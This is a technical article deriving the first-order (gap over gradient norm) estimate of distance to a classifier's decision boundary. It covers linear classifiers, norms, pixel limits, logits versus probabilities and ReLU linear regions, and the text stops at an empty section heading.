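# First-order approximation of distance to a classifier's decision boundary

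## What the estimate measures and how it is defined

The first-order approximation of distance to a decision boundary is a quick estimate of how far a classifier's input must move before the predicted class changes. It equals the gap between two class scores divided by the norm of that gap's gradient with respect to the input. The calculation requires only the scores and their derivatives at a single point, whereas finding the exact distance can require a very large search.

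A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. For an input vector x, a neural network classifier computes a raw score f_k(x), called a logit, for every class k, and returns the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but it preserves their order, so the logits alone determine the label.

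The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Its distance from an input x is the size of the smallest change to x that can alter the label, which is often tiny for image classifiers. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph of a whale that a network labels a turtle after a slight change to the pixels. If the boundary is at least γ away from x, no change smaller than γ can alter the label.

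### The true distance

Write c for the class that the network predicts at x. The score gap for a rival class k is

$$F_k(x) = f_c(x) - f_k(x).$$

The gap between the logits of classes c and k is positive where c scores higher than k and zero where they tie. This gap is a difference between network outputs, whereas the distance to the boundary is measured in input space. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "logit margin" for the gap and "margin" for the distance. The size of the gap alone does not indicate the distance, because multiplying every logit by ten makes every gap ten times larger without moving the boundary.

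The true distance d(x) is the solution of a constrained minimization:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_k(x+\delta) = 0 \text{ for some } k \neq c.$$

Here δ is the change to the input, and the bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ. The L2 norm is straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

This definition has a small gap, because classes c and k can tie at a point where another class outscores both, and such a point is not on the decision boundary. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove that this does not change the distance as long as the logits are continuous and c is the sole winner at x. On the straight line from x to such a tie, the other class starts behind c and ends ahead of it, so it must tie with c somewhere in between. The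 first point on the line where any class ties with c is on the decision boundary and is closer to x. So it is enough to find the nearest tie with each rival separately and keep the smallest distance.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

The set of inputs where F_k is zero is usually a curved or folded surface, which makes the problem non-convex. A search can stop at a boundary point that is nearer to the input than all its neighbours, even though a nearer one exists elsewhere.

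For networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an incoming value z, deciding whether the label changes anywhere within a given radius of x is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved this in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), extending earlier work by Katz and colleagues. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide this for every such network, and computing the distance itself is at least as hard.

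*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a compact construction for encoding a Boolean formula in a ReLU network. The formula has m clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations, and the network has one input per variable. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the output is the number of clauses they satisfy. When inputs lie between 0 and 1, rounding them all to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The output is 0 when every input is ½.

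Thresholding this output at m − ½ gives a classifier that answers "yes" above the threshold and "no" otherwise. It answers "no" at the midpoint. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the classifier answers "yes" somewhere within L-infinity distance ½ of the midpoint. If no assignment does, it never answers "yes". A fast way to compute the distance from the midpoint to the boundary would therefore give a fast way to solve satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

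These are worst-case results, so they may not describe a network trained on photographs, but the hardness does not depend on perfectly tuned weights. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian that even when small random noise is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve efficiently. Approximating the distance can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true L1 distance for a network of n neurons.

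Exact tools exist for small networks, and their makers have compared them in a yearly competition since 2020. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives a method that finds the exact distance for some inputs with little computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification remains a challenge in practice beyond a few million neurons. A formula that needs only a few gradients is therefore appealing.

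### Deriving the one-step estimate

Start with two classes, so that there is a single gap F. The input gradient ∇F(x) is the vector of derivatives of F with respect to each input coordinate. For a small change δ, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(x) + \nabla F(x)\cdot\delta.$$

Now pretend that the approximation is exact and ask where the right-hand side reaches zero. That happens whenever ∇F(x)·δ = −F(x), which describes a flat plane of possible changes. We want the shortest one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

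$$F(x) = |\nabla F(x)\cdot\delta| \le \|\nabla F(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

so δ must have length at least F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖₂. A change that points straight against the gradient achieves this length:

$$\delta^* = -\frac{F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla F(x), \qquad \|\delta^*\|_2 = \frac{F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|_2}.$$

The ratio works like an arrival time calculation. It divides the remaining gap by how fast the gap closes per unit of distance in the direction that closes it fastest, and assumes that this rate stays constant.

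For other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz and the gradient takes the dual norm, written ‖·‖∗. If L-infinity measures the perturbation, L1 measures the gradient. With more than two classes, repeat the calculation for every rival and keep the smallest result. This is the one-step estimate:

$$\hat d(x) = \min_{k \neq c} \frac{F_k(x)}{\|\nabla F_k(x)\|_*}.$$

The class with the smallest estimated distance may not be the one with the second-highest score. A class with a score gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 1 is an estimated 2 units away, while one with a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 6 is an estimated 0.5 units away.

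Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change the estimate, because the factor cancels. Switching from logits to probabilities does change it, even though the boundary stays the same. With two classes, using the difference in probabilities instead of the difference in logits, F, gives sinh(F)/‖∇F‖ instead of F/‖∇F‖. When F is 5, that is about 15 times larger. The estimate therefore depends on the function used to describe the boundary as well as on the boundary itself, which is one reason to choose logits from the start.

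The true shortest change is x* − x, where x* is the nearest boundary point. If the boundary is smooth at x*, the standard Lagrange condition for the L2 problem, which Alexandr and colleagues write out, requires this change to be parallel to the gradient at x*. The one-step estimate δ* uses the gradient at x instead, because x* is unknown. As a result, δ* may have the wrong direction, or the wrong length even when its direction is right.

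A circular boundary shows that the estimated distance can be too large or too small. A two-class classifier on the plane with logits 4 − ‖x‖² and 0 has such a boundary, a circle of radius 2.

- From a point 1 unit from the centre, the gap is 3 and the gradient norm is 2. The estimate is 1.5, and the true distance is 1.
- From a point 4 units from the centre, the gap is 12 and the gradient norm is 8. The estimate is again 1.5, and the true distance is 2.

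At the centre itself the gradient vanishes and the formula breaks down completely, although the boundary is just 2 units away.

### Distances that end at a real point

Two other quantities use the same gradient but check the result against the classifier. The gradient-line distance t(x) is the distance from x to the boundary along a straight line in the direction of the gradient at x. The DeepFool distance is the norm of the total change made by repeating the one-step move until the label changes.

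A gradient-line search ends at a boundary point, and DeepFool ends at a misclassified one. Since d(x) is the smallest change that reaches the boundary, neither method can give a distance smaller than d(x). In the circle example, the gradient line happens to point toward the nearest boundary point, so t(x) is exact from both starting points. DeepFool, starting 1 unit from the centre, crosses the circle on its first move and stops with a distance of 1.5. This overestimates d(x), but it is the length of a change that does cause misclassification.

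Attacks, which are heuristic searches for a label change, never underestimate the distance to the decision boundary, but how much they overestimate it varies a lot. Marro and Lombardi ran a pool of seven attacks on networks small enough for an exact solver, and the pool's best answers exceeded the true distance by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found that attacks of the time sometimes overestimated the distance drastically.

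The one-step estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on the true distance. Computing it does not involve evaluating the classifier at x + δ*, so that point may lie short of the boundary or well past it. The inequality in the derivation proves that no smaller change reaches the boundary of the linear approximation, but a smaller change may still cross the network's boundary.

In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) searched for the lowest-cost set of edits that would get a Twitter bot past a detector. Their search algorithm, A*, is guaranteed to find it only if its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. They warned that the first-order estimate can be too high for a nonlinear classifier, which removes the guarantee. When they tried it on one such detector, every answer still had the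 lowest possible cost. That is encouraging for the estimate as a rule of thumb, but the result comes from a single detector.

### Where the ratio came from

The formula is much older than deep learning. It is based on the school-geometry formula for the distance from a point x to the plane w·x + b = 0, which is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Here w is the gradient of w·x + b with respect to x.

The next step came from computer vision, in work on fitting curves to noisy points. If an equation C(x) = 0 describes an ellipse, the value of C at a measured point is a poor guide to the point's distance from the ellipse, because rescaling the equation changes the value without moving the curve. A logit gap has the same problem. In 1982 Sampson divided the value of C by the norm of its gradient to approximate the distance from points to conics. Taubin independently derived the same approximation and published it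 in *Estimation of Planar Curves, Surfaces, and Nonplanar Space Curves* (1991). In a 1993 follow-up, *Improved algorithm for algebraic curve and surface fitting*, he reported that experiments with the exact distance had shown the limits of this ratio, and he proposed a more complex replacement.

The field still uses the ratio under the name "Sampson error", usually squared. Rydell, Torres and Larsson (2024), in *Revisiting Sampson Approximations for Geometric Estimation Problems*, worked out how wrong it can be when C is quadratic. In the notation used here, their upper bound is

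$$\hat d \;\le\; d + \frac{\rho}{2\|\nabla F\|_2}\,d^2,$$

where ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, a measure of how sharply F curves. The first circle point meets this bound exactly, since 1 + 2/(2·2) = 1.5. In the other direction, they show that the true distance is at most twice the estimate, provided the curvature is mild compared with the gradient and the gap. A neural network is rarely quadratic, so these particular bounds do not carry over, but the lesson about curvature does.

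The ratio reached deep learning around 2015, apparently several times. DeepFool dates from that year. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, credit Huang and colleagues with an independent derivation in 2015 and cite similar linearizations in 2017 by Hein and Andriushchenko and by Matyasko and Chau. Another 2018 paper, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, derives the formula geometrically. It starts with the distance from a point to a plane tangent to the boundary, then substitutes the logit gap for the plane's equation, assuming that x lies near the point of contact.

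## A linear classifier, where the estimate is exact in every norm

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant, f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both work this way. Subtracting one such logit from another leaves a function of the same kind, so the score gap between the predicted class c and a rival k is

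$$F(x) = w\cdot x + b, \qquad w = w_c - w_k.$$

The gradient of F is w at every input, so the first-order expansion F(x+δ) = F(x) + w·δ holds exactly and the one-step estimate is exact too. In L2, the estimate is the standard formula for the distance from a point to a plane. The other norms need a short proof, which also gives the smallest δ that reaches the boundary.

### The proof

Let the L_p norm measure the perturbation, where p is any number from 1 to infinity:

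$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

*Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming* (Mangasarian, 2003) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value of w·u over all vectors u that have length one in the original norm. This is the most that a linear score can change per unit of perturbation. The dual of L_p is L_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose that some change δ reaches the boundary. Then w·δ = −F(x), and Hölder's inequality gives

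$$|F(x)| = |w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

So δ has length at least |F(x)|/‖w‖_q. This holds for every change that reaches the boundary, and it remains to find one that is no longer than this. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, try

$$\delta^*_i = -F(x)\,\frac{|w_i|^{q-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)}{\|w\|_q^{\,q}}.$$

Multiplying each δ*_i by w_i and adding up gives −F(x) times Σ|w_i|^q/‖w‖_q^q, which is just −F(x), so the change lands on the boundary. For its length, note that (q−1)p = q. The p-th powers of the numerators therefore add up to ‖w‖_q^q as well, and

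$$\|\delta^*\|_p = |F(x)|\,\frac{\|w\|_q^{\,q/p}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q}} = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_q},$$

because q/p = q − 1. The lower bound and the length of an actual change agree, so this is the true distance. The only requirement is that w is not zero. If it is zero, the gap is constant and the two classes have no boundary between them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this perturbation as the update step when they extend DeepFool beyond L2, and cite Hölder's inequality for the lower bound. At p = 1 the exponent q is infinite, so the expression makes sense only as a limit. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) therefore treats p = 1 and p = ∞ separately.

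The result predates the interest in fooling neural networks. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm, and the journal version followed in 1999. He wanted to find the plane that separates two sets of points with the smallest total distance from the misclassified points to the plane. Computing the distance to a given plane takes one division, but choosing the best plane is much harder. He showed that a related decision problem is NP-complete for every L_p norm except L1. Plastria, De Bruyne and Carrizosa (2007), in *Alternating local search based VNS for linear classification*, used heuristic searches for the same problem. Because rescaling w and b together doesn't move the plane, they chose the scale at which the dual norm of w equals 1, so that the absolute value of the score is the distance.

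*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which takes the formula from a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis, points out that the best direction depends on the input only through the sign of F(x). All inputs on the same side of the plane therefore share one best direction and differ only in their distance from the plane. This property is special to linear scores and is a large part of what makes them easy to work with.

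### The shortest change in L2, L-infinity and L1

Three norms cover most uses, and their shortest changes look quite different.

In L2 the change runs straight against the weight vector:

$$\delta^* = -\frac{F(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad d_2 = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

In L-infinity only the largest coordinate change counts, so once one coordinate has moved by some amount, moving the others by the same amount is free. Every coordinate therefore moves equally far, up or down according to the sign of its weight:

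$$\delta^*_i = -\frac{F(x)}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad d_\infty = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

In L1 the changes to all the coordinates add up, and each unit of change should go where it has the most effect. The whole change falls on the coordinate j with the largest absolute weight:

$$\delta^*_j = -\frac{F(x)}{w_j}, \quad \delta^*_i = 0 \text{ for } i \ne j, \qquad d_1 = \frac{|F(x)|}{\max_i |w_i|}.$$

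If several coordinates tie for the largest weight, any split of the change among them is equally short.

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, explains why the proof uses Hölder's inequality. One can solve the L2 problem by differentiating a Lagrangian, but this method fails for the L-infinity norm, which is not differentiable. Guessing a perturbation and checking that it attains Hölder's bound avoids the need to differentiate.

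In an example with a gap of 10 and weights w = (3, −4), the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of w are 7, 5 and 4. The distance in each norm is the gap divided by the dual norm of w, which gives 10/4 = 2.5 in L1, 10/5 = 2 in L2 and 10/7 ≈ 1.43 in L-infinity. The table lists the size of each of the three shortest changes in all three norms.

| Change to the input | Size in L1 | Size in L2 | Size in L-infinity |
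|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5), shortest in L1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (−1.2, 1.6), shortest in L2 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| (−1.43, 1.43), shortest in L-infinity | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 |

All three changes reduce the gap by exactly 10. For instance, 3 × (−1.2) − 4 × 1.6 = −10. Each is the shortest in its own norm and longer than necessary in the other two. A common mistake is to divide by the norm that measures the perturbation instead of its dual. Here that would give 10/4 = 2.5 for L-infinity, 75% too large.

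The dual norm also affects how people train linear classifiers. A support vector machine has two parallel planes, w·x = γ + 1 and w·x = γ − 1, around its boundary, and it is trained to make the distance between them, called the margin, large. Mangasarian's 2003 paper gives this distance as 2/‖w‖_q when L_p measures distance. Penalizing the L2 norm of w, as the standard method does, therefore widens the L2 margin, while penalizing the L1 norm widens the L-infinity margin.

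Mangasarian then proposed minimizing the total distance of the misclassified points divided by this margin. Both quantities have the same dual norm in the denominator, so it cancels. The result, which he called "somewhat surprising", is the same linear program for every L_p norm.

### How the norms part in high dimension

With two coordinates the three distances are of similar size. With thousands they need not be. Suppose that all n weights have the same absolute value a. Then ‖w‖₁ = na and ‖w‖₂ = √n·a, so

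$$d_\infty = \frac{|F|}{na}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{|F|}{\sqrt{n}\,a}, \qquad d_1 = \frac{|F|}{a}.$$

If a linear classifier's weights all have the same magnitude, the L2 distance to the boundary is √n times the L-infinity distance, and the L1 distance is √n times the L2 distance. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, and √784 is 28. If the boundary is 0.01 away in L-infinity, it is 0.28 away in L2 and 7.84 away in L1. All three measure the same gap, so a distance means little unless its norm is given.

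The ratio of the L2 distance to the L-infinity distance ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √n, when all n weights have equal magnitude. When only one weight is nonzero, the L1 distance also equals the other two.

The denominator ‖w‖₁ also appears in a well-known explanation of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change a classifier's answer. Changing every coordinate by ε in the right direction moves a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, a total that grows with the number of coordinates even though each changes by only ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, calls this calculation the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are not merely numerical accidents. The calculation doesn't establish whether a deep network behaves enough like a linear score for the same explanation to hold.

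The factor also complicates comparisons between attacks, because L2 and L-infinity limits with the same value allow very different amounts of change. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), which uses a linear classifier to perturb training data, applies the inequality ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n‖δ‖∞ to put its L2 and L-infinity perturbations on a common scale.

Real weights fall between the extremes. Kulynych and colleagues tried the first-order estimate on a nonlinear Twitter bot detector, but they also trained a logistic regression that detects bots with 88% accuracy. For this linear detector, the average distances were 2.18 in L1, 0.52 in L2 and 0.059 in L-infinity. In a two-class linear classifier, the ratio between distances in two norms is the same for every input because F cancels, so the ratios of these averages depend only on the weights. The L2 distance is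 about 8.8 times the L-infinity distance, while the L1 distance is only about 4.2 times the L2 distance. Weights of equal magnitude would make the two ratios the same, so some features must have much larger weights than others.

Uneven weights are a weakness when changes are measured in L1, because only the largest weight matters there. Raviv, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization*, used this to harden neural networks with binary inputs, such as malware detectors. They treated a single neuron as a linear classifier and asked which weights would maximize its average L1 distance to the boundary over all inputs, with the threshold held fixed. Replacing every weight by its sign, +1 or −1, achieves this maximum and leaves no coordinate a better target than any other. Because the replacement also moves the neuron's boundary and puts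 some inputs on the wrong side, Raviv and colleagues changed only a chosen subset of neurons.

Two of the distances constrain the third. Since ‖w‖₂² is the sum of |w_i|·|w_i|, it is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest |w_i|. Dividing F² by both sides gives

$$d_2 \ge \sqrt{d_1\, d_\infty}.$$

For the bot detector's averages, the right-hand side is 0.36 and the actual L2 figure is 0.52. The dimension n does not appear in this bound.

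*Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) uses a geometric argument to get a similar result for every p. Suppose that the label is constant on an L1 ball and on an L-infinity ball around x. For a two-class linear classifier, the inputs with that label form a half-space. This half-space is convex, so it contains the convex hull of the two balls. The hull contains an L_p ball whose radius does not depend on the input dimension n. Without linearity, the label is guaranteed only on the two balls, and the L_p ball that fits inside their union shrinks as n grows.

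### What pixel limits change

The formula |F|/‖w‖_q ignores limits on input values. For an image with an L1 distance of 7.84, the shortest change alters a single pixel by 7.84, but pixel values can only range from 0 to 1. Enforcing this range rules out some changes, so the distance to the boundary can't get smaller. The formula still gives a lower bound, but it may no longer be exact.

Sometimes no valid image lies on the boundary. The gap is lowest when every pixel with a positive weight is 0 and every pixel with a negative weight is 1. If the gap is still positive there, every possible image gets the same label. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses an interval test of this kind to check whether a plane meets a box. In the example with w = (3, −4), the pixel limits allow the gap to fall by at most 3 + 4 = 7, wherever the image starts, so a gap of 10 cannot reach zero.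 The formula still returns an L2 distance of 2, but the boundary point at that distance is outside the pixel limits.

When the boundary is within reach, the exact distance takes slightly more work than one division. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, solved the limited problem for all three norms. Each solution takes time proportional to n log n, about the cost of sorting the pixels:

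- In L2, all pixels move in proportion to their weights, as before. A pixel that hits 0 or 1 stays there, and the others continue until the gap closes.
- In L-infinity, every pixel moves by the same amount t, or as far as its limit allows. The distance is the smallest t that closes the gap.
- In L1, the pixel with the largest weight moves first. If it reaches its limit before the gap closes, the pixel with the next largest weight takes over, and so on.

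If w is still (3, −4) but the gap is 1 and the image is (0.5, 0.9), the shortest L2 change without pixel limits is (−0.12, 0.16), of length 0.2. This would raise the second pixel to 1.06, above the limit of 1. With the limits in force, that pixel can rise by only 0.1, which removes 0.4 from the gap, so the first pixel must fall by 0.2 to remove the other 0.6. The shortest L2 change is then (−0.2, 0.1), of length 0.224. With only two pixels, this happens to be the shortest change in the L-infinity and L1 norms as well. The limits raise the L-infinity distance from 0.143 to 0.2 and the L1 distance from 0.25 to 0.3.

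Computing the change without limits and then clipping the result to the allowed range can leave the label unchanged, even when the classifier is linear. In this example, clipping gives (−0.12, 0.1), which reduces the gap by only 0.76, too little to change the label. Croce and Hein point out that DeepFool, which repeats the estimate until the label changes, clips in this way. Their attack uses the exact solution at every step, and if no allowed image lies on the plane, it moves to the corner of the box nearest the plane.

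Limits on the input can matter far more than this. In the bot detector, most features were counts that Kulynych and colleagues had sorted into 20 ranges, with one binary input per range. Moving an account into a neighbouring range switches one input off and another on, an L1 change of 2, and no smaller change to that feature is possible. They searched for the smallest feasible edits and compared their L1 distance with the formula's. The feasible distance was up to 26 times larger, and up to 486 times larger when the edited account had to pass as human with at least 75% confidence. The formula was exact for continuous space, but most points in that space do not correspond to any possible Twitter account. The larger distances did not make the detector safe, because an attacker needed only 2.2 feature changes on average to get a bot past it.

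### Many classes

With more than two classes, each rival k has its own plane F_k = 0, where it ties with the predicted class c. The inputs that receive label c are those on the correct side of all these planes at once:

$$P = \{z : F_k(z) \ge 0 \text{ for every } k \ne c\}.$$

This set is a convex polyhedron, possibly one that extends to infinity in some directions. Its flat faces are the places where c ties with a rival for the top score. To change the label, an input has to leave P, and to leave P it has to cross at least one plane. The shortest way out leads to the nearest plane:

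$$d(x) = \min_{k\ne c} \frac{F_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|_q}.$$

Some rival classes may have planes that do not touch P, because another class's logit always exceeds c's first. As with any continuous logits, ties on these planes do not affect the minimum, so the one-step estimate is exact for any number of classes. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a lower bound on the distance for classifiers with continuous gradients, and they note that linear classifiers attain this bound in every L_p norm.

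A linear classifier with K classes describes P as an intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, which makes the distance from an inside point to the surface easy to compute. Mangasarian (1997), in *Polyhedral Boundary Projection*, compared this way of describing a polyhedron with giving only a set of points that span it, such as its corners. With m half-spaces, the distance is the smallest of m easily computed numbers. With only the spanning points, finding the distance is a non-convex optimization problem.

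When the runner-up class resembles the predicted class, its boundary with the predicted class can easily be further from the input than the boundary for a class with a lower logit. The two similar classes have nearly the same weight vectors, so the difference between those vectors has a small norm, and the gap between the two logits closes slowly whichever way the input moves.

The nearest rival can also depend on the norm. The rival in the earlier example has gap 10 and weight difference (3, −4). If a second rival has gap 11 and weight difference (5, 0), it is 2.2 units away in all three norms. The first rival is nearer than that in L2, at 2 units, and in L-infinity, at 1.43, but farther in L1, at 2.5.

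For a linear classifier, checking all the rivals takes almost no computation, since the weights are already known. A deep network needs a separate gradient for each class, which takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes. To reduce this, Croce and Hein suggest an attack that targets only the highest-scoring rivals, one at a time. The same shortcut could raise the one-step estimate but never lower it, because it takes a minimum over fewer classes.

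The simple minimum is the distance to the nearest boundary with any other class. Reaching a particular class can require moving farther. For example, a classifier with one input coordinate x might have three classes with logits 0, x − 1 and 2x − 4. At x = 0 the first class wins. The second class overtakes it at x = 1, which is the true distance to the boundary. The third class ties with the first at x = 2, but the second outscores both there, and the third does not win until x = 3. To reach a chosen target class, the input must satisfy every inequality involving that class at once, so the distance to the plane where the target ties with the original class is only a lower bound. Chan likewise notes that an untargeted attack succeeds anywhere outside P, while a targeted one must end inside another class's region.

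The L2 distance also has a simple upper limit, because one way to reach a plane from x is to go through the all-zero input. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) applies the plane formula to each rival in turn and obtains the bound ‖x‖₂ + λ, where λ is no smaller than the distance from the all-zero input to any of the planes. If the constants b_k are all zero, every logit is zero at the all-zero input, so all classes tie there and no input is further from the boundary than its own length.

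### Logits and probabilities

All of this assumes that F is a difference of logits. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the estimate, and neither does adding the same amount to every logit, because that amount cancels in F.

Switching to softmax probabilities does change it. The sinh formula for two classes comes from a short calculation. With a logit gap z = F(x), the predicted class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the two probabilities differ by tanh(z/2). That difference is zero exactly where z is zero, so it describes the same boundary. Its gradient is

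$$\nabla \tanh(z/2) = \frac{w}{2\cosh^2(z/2)}.$$

Dividing the difference by the norm of this gradient gives

$$\frac{2\,|\tanh(z/2)|\cosh^2(z/2)}{\|w\|} = \frac{2\sinh(|z|/2)\cosh(z/2)}{\|w\|} = \frac{\sinh|z|}{\|w\|},$$

where the true distance is |z|/‖w‖ and ‖w‖ is the dual norm throughout. The table gives both results for ‖w‖ = 1.

| Logit gap z | Distance from logits (exact) | Distance from probabilities |
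|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 4 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 11,013 |

Near the boundary, the estimates from logits and probabilities agree. At a logit gap of 4, where the classifier is about 98% confident, the probabilities give 27.3/‖w‖ instead of 4/‖w‖, nearly seven times the true distance. The error always makes the input look safer than it is, because softmax flattens out at high confidence. The probabilities barely respond to a small change in the input, and the formula extrapolates from that slow response to the boundary.

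The estimate from probabilities also depends on the scale of the logits. For an input with a logit gap of 0.4 and ‖w‖ = 1, the estimate is 0.41, close to the true distance of 0.4. Multiplying both logits by ten changes no label, so the true distance is still 0.4, but the estimate becomes sinh(4)/10, or 2.73.

With two classes, softmax at least keeps the gradient a multiple of w. With three or more, the difference between two probabilities also depends on all the other logits, so its gradient generally points in a different direction. Log-probabilities avoid this problem and can be used directly in the formula. Softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

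The flattening also causes trouble in practice, because many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Croce and Hein show that, for a correctly classified input, this gradient shrinks towards zero as the logits grow and eventually becomes exactly zero in finite-precision arithmetic. They tested a 110-layer network that other researchers had proposed as a defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps along the loss gradient, and let it change each colour value by at most 8/255. The network still classified 90.2% of the images correctly. Croce and Hein then divided all the logits by a million, which does not change any predicted label, and the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size.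 Their own attack, which uses differences of logits, reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

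## A ReLU network, where the estimate is exact within one linear region

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and acts as a linear classifier within each one. The one-step estimate at x is the exact distance to the boundary of the linear classifier that applies around x. It is also the exact distance to the network's decision boundary if that boundary is closer to x than the edge of the region is.

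### How the network splits into pieces

A ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z), is on when its input z is positive and off when z is negative. Once we know which units are on, we can replace each unit with multiplication by 1 if it is on or 0 if it is off, which makes the network an affine function.

In the first hidden layer, the incoming values are W₁x + b₁. Each is an affine function of x, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, so a unit switches on or off at a flat plane in input space. The inputs that give this layer the same on/off pattern as x lie on the same side of all its planes as x does. Let S₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For all these inputs, the second layer receives

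$$z^{(2)} = W_2 S_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

which is affine again. The second layer's units therefore also switch at flat planes, as long as the first layer keeps its pattern, and the argument repeats up to the last hidden layer. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove by this induction that the inputs sharing one complete pattern form an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. Such a set is a convex polyhedron, and it is the linear region of x. With L hidden layers, the logits there are f(x) = Vx + a, where

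$$V = W_{L+1} S_L W_L \cdots S_1 W_1.$$

The slope of an affine function is its gradient, so row k of V is the input gradient of logit k, which automatic differentiation computes at x. This gradient is the same throughout the region.

A linear region can have many sides. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) examines a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The units contribute 3,072 inequalities per region and the limits on pixel values add another 1,568, although many of these are redundant.

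Convolutional layers fit the same description, because they are linear layers with most weights set to zero. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do too. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, only adds more inequalities to those that define the linear region.

Some papers define a linear region differently, as a connected set on which the network's gradient is constant. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that such sets need not be convex. For example, if a whole layer is off, switching units in earlier layers has no effect on the output, so the regions for several on/off patterns merge into one larger set. The definition by pattern is more conservative, since the network is affine throughout each region and may stay affine past its edge.

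### The region radius

The region radius r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest edge of its region. Inside the region, the incoming value z_j of each hidden unit is affine, so the plane-distance formula from the linear case applies to it directly:

$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_q}.$$

Replacing the score gap in the one-step estimate with a hidden unit's pre-activation gives a ratio for that unit. The smallest of these ratios is the distance to the nearest point where a unit switches on or off. A unit whose gradient is zero cannot switch within the region, so it is excluded from the minimum.

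Redundant inequalities do not affect this minimum because the nearest plane is always an actual edge of the region. Similarly, points where two classes tie but a third scores higher do not affect the distance to the decision boundary.

The radius takes more computation than the estimate it is meant to check, because it needs one gradient per hidden unit rather than one per rival class. To compute these gradients faster, Lee and colleagues lock every unit in the state it has at x, which makes the network affine everywhere. They then run it on the all-zero input and on each input that has a single coordinate set to 1. Subtracting a unit's value at the all-zero input from its value at one of the others gives one of its derivatives, and all these inputs can run in parallel. In a training method that needs all these gradients, each step ran about 12 times faster than with back-propagation. For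 colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, which have about 270,000 coordinates, they still judged that the radius took too much computation without a cluster of GPUs.

### When the estimate is exact

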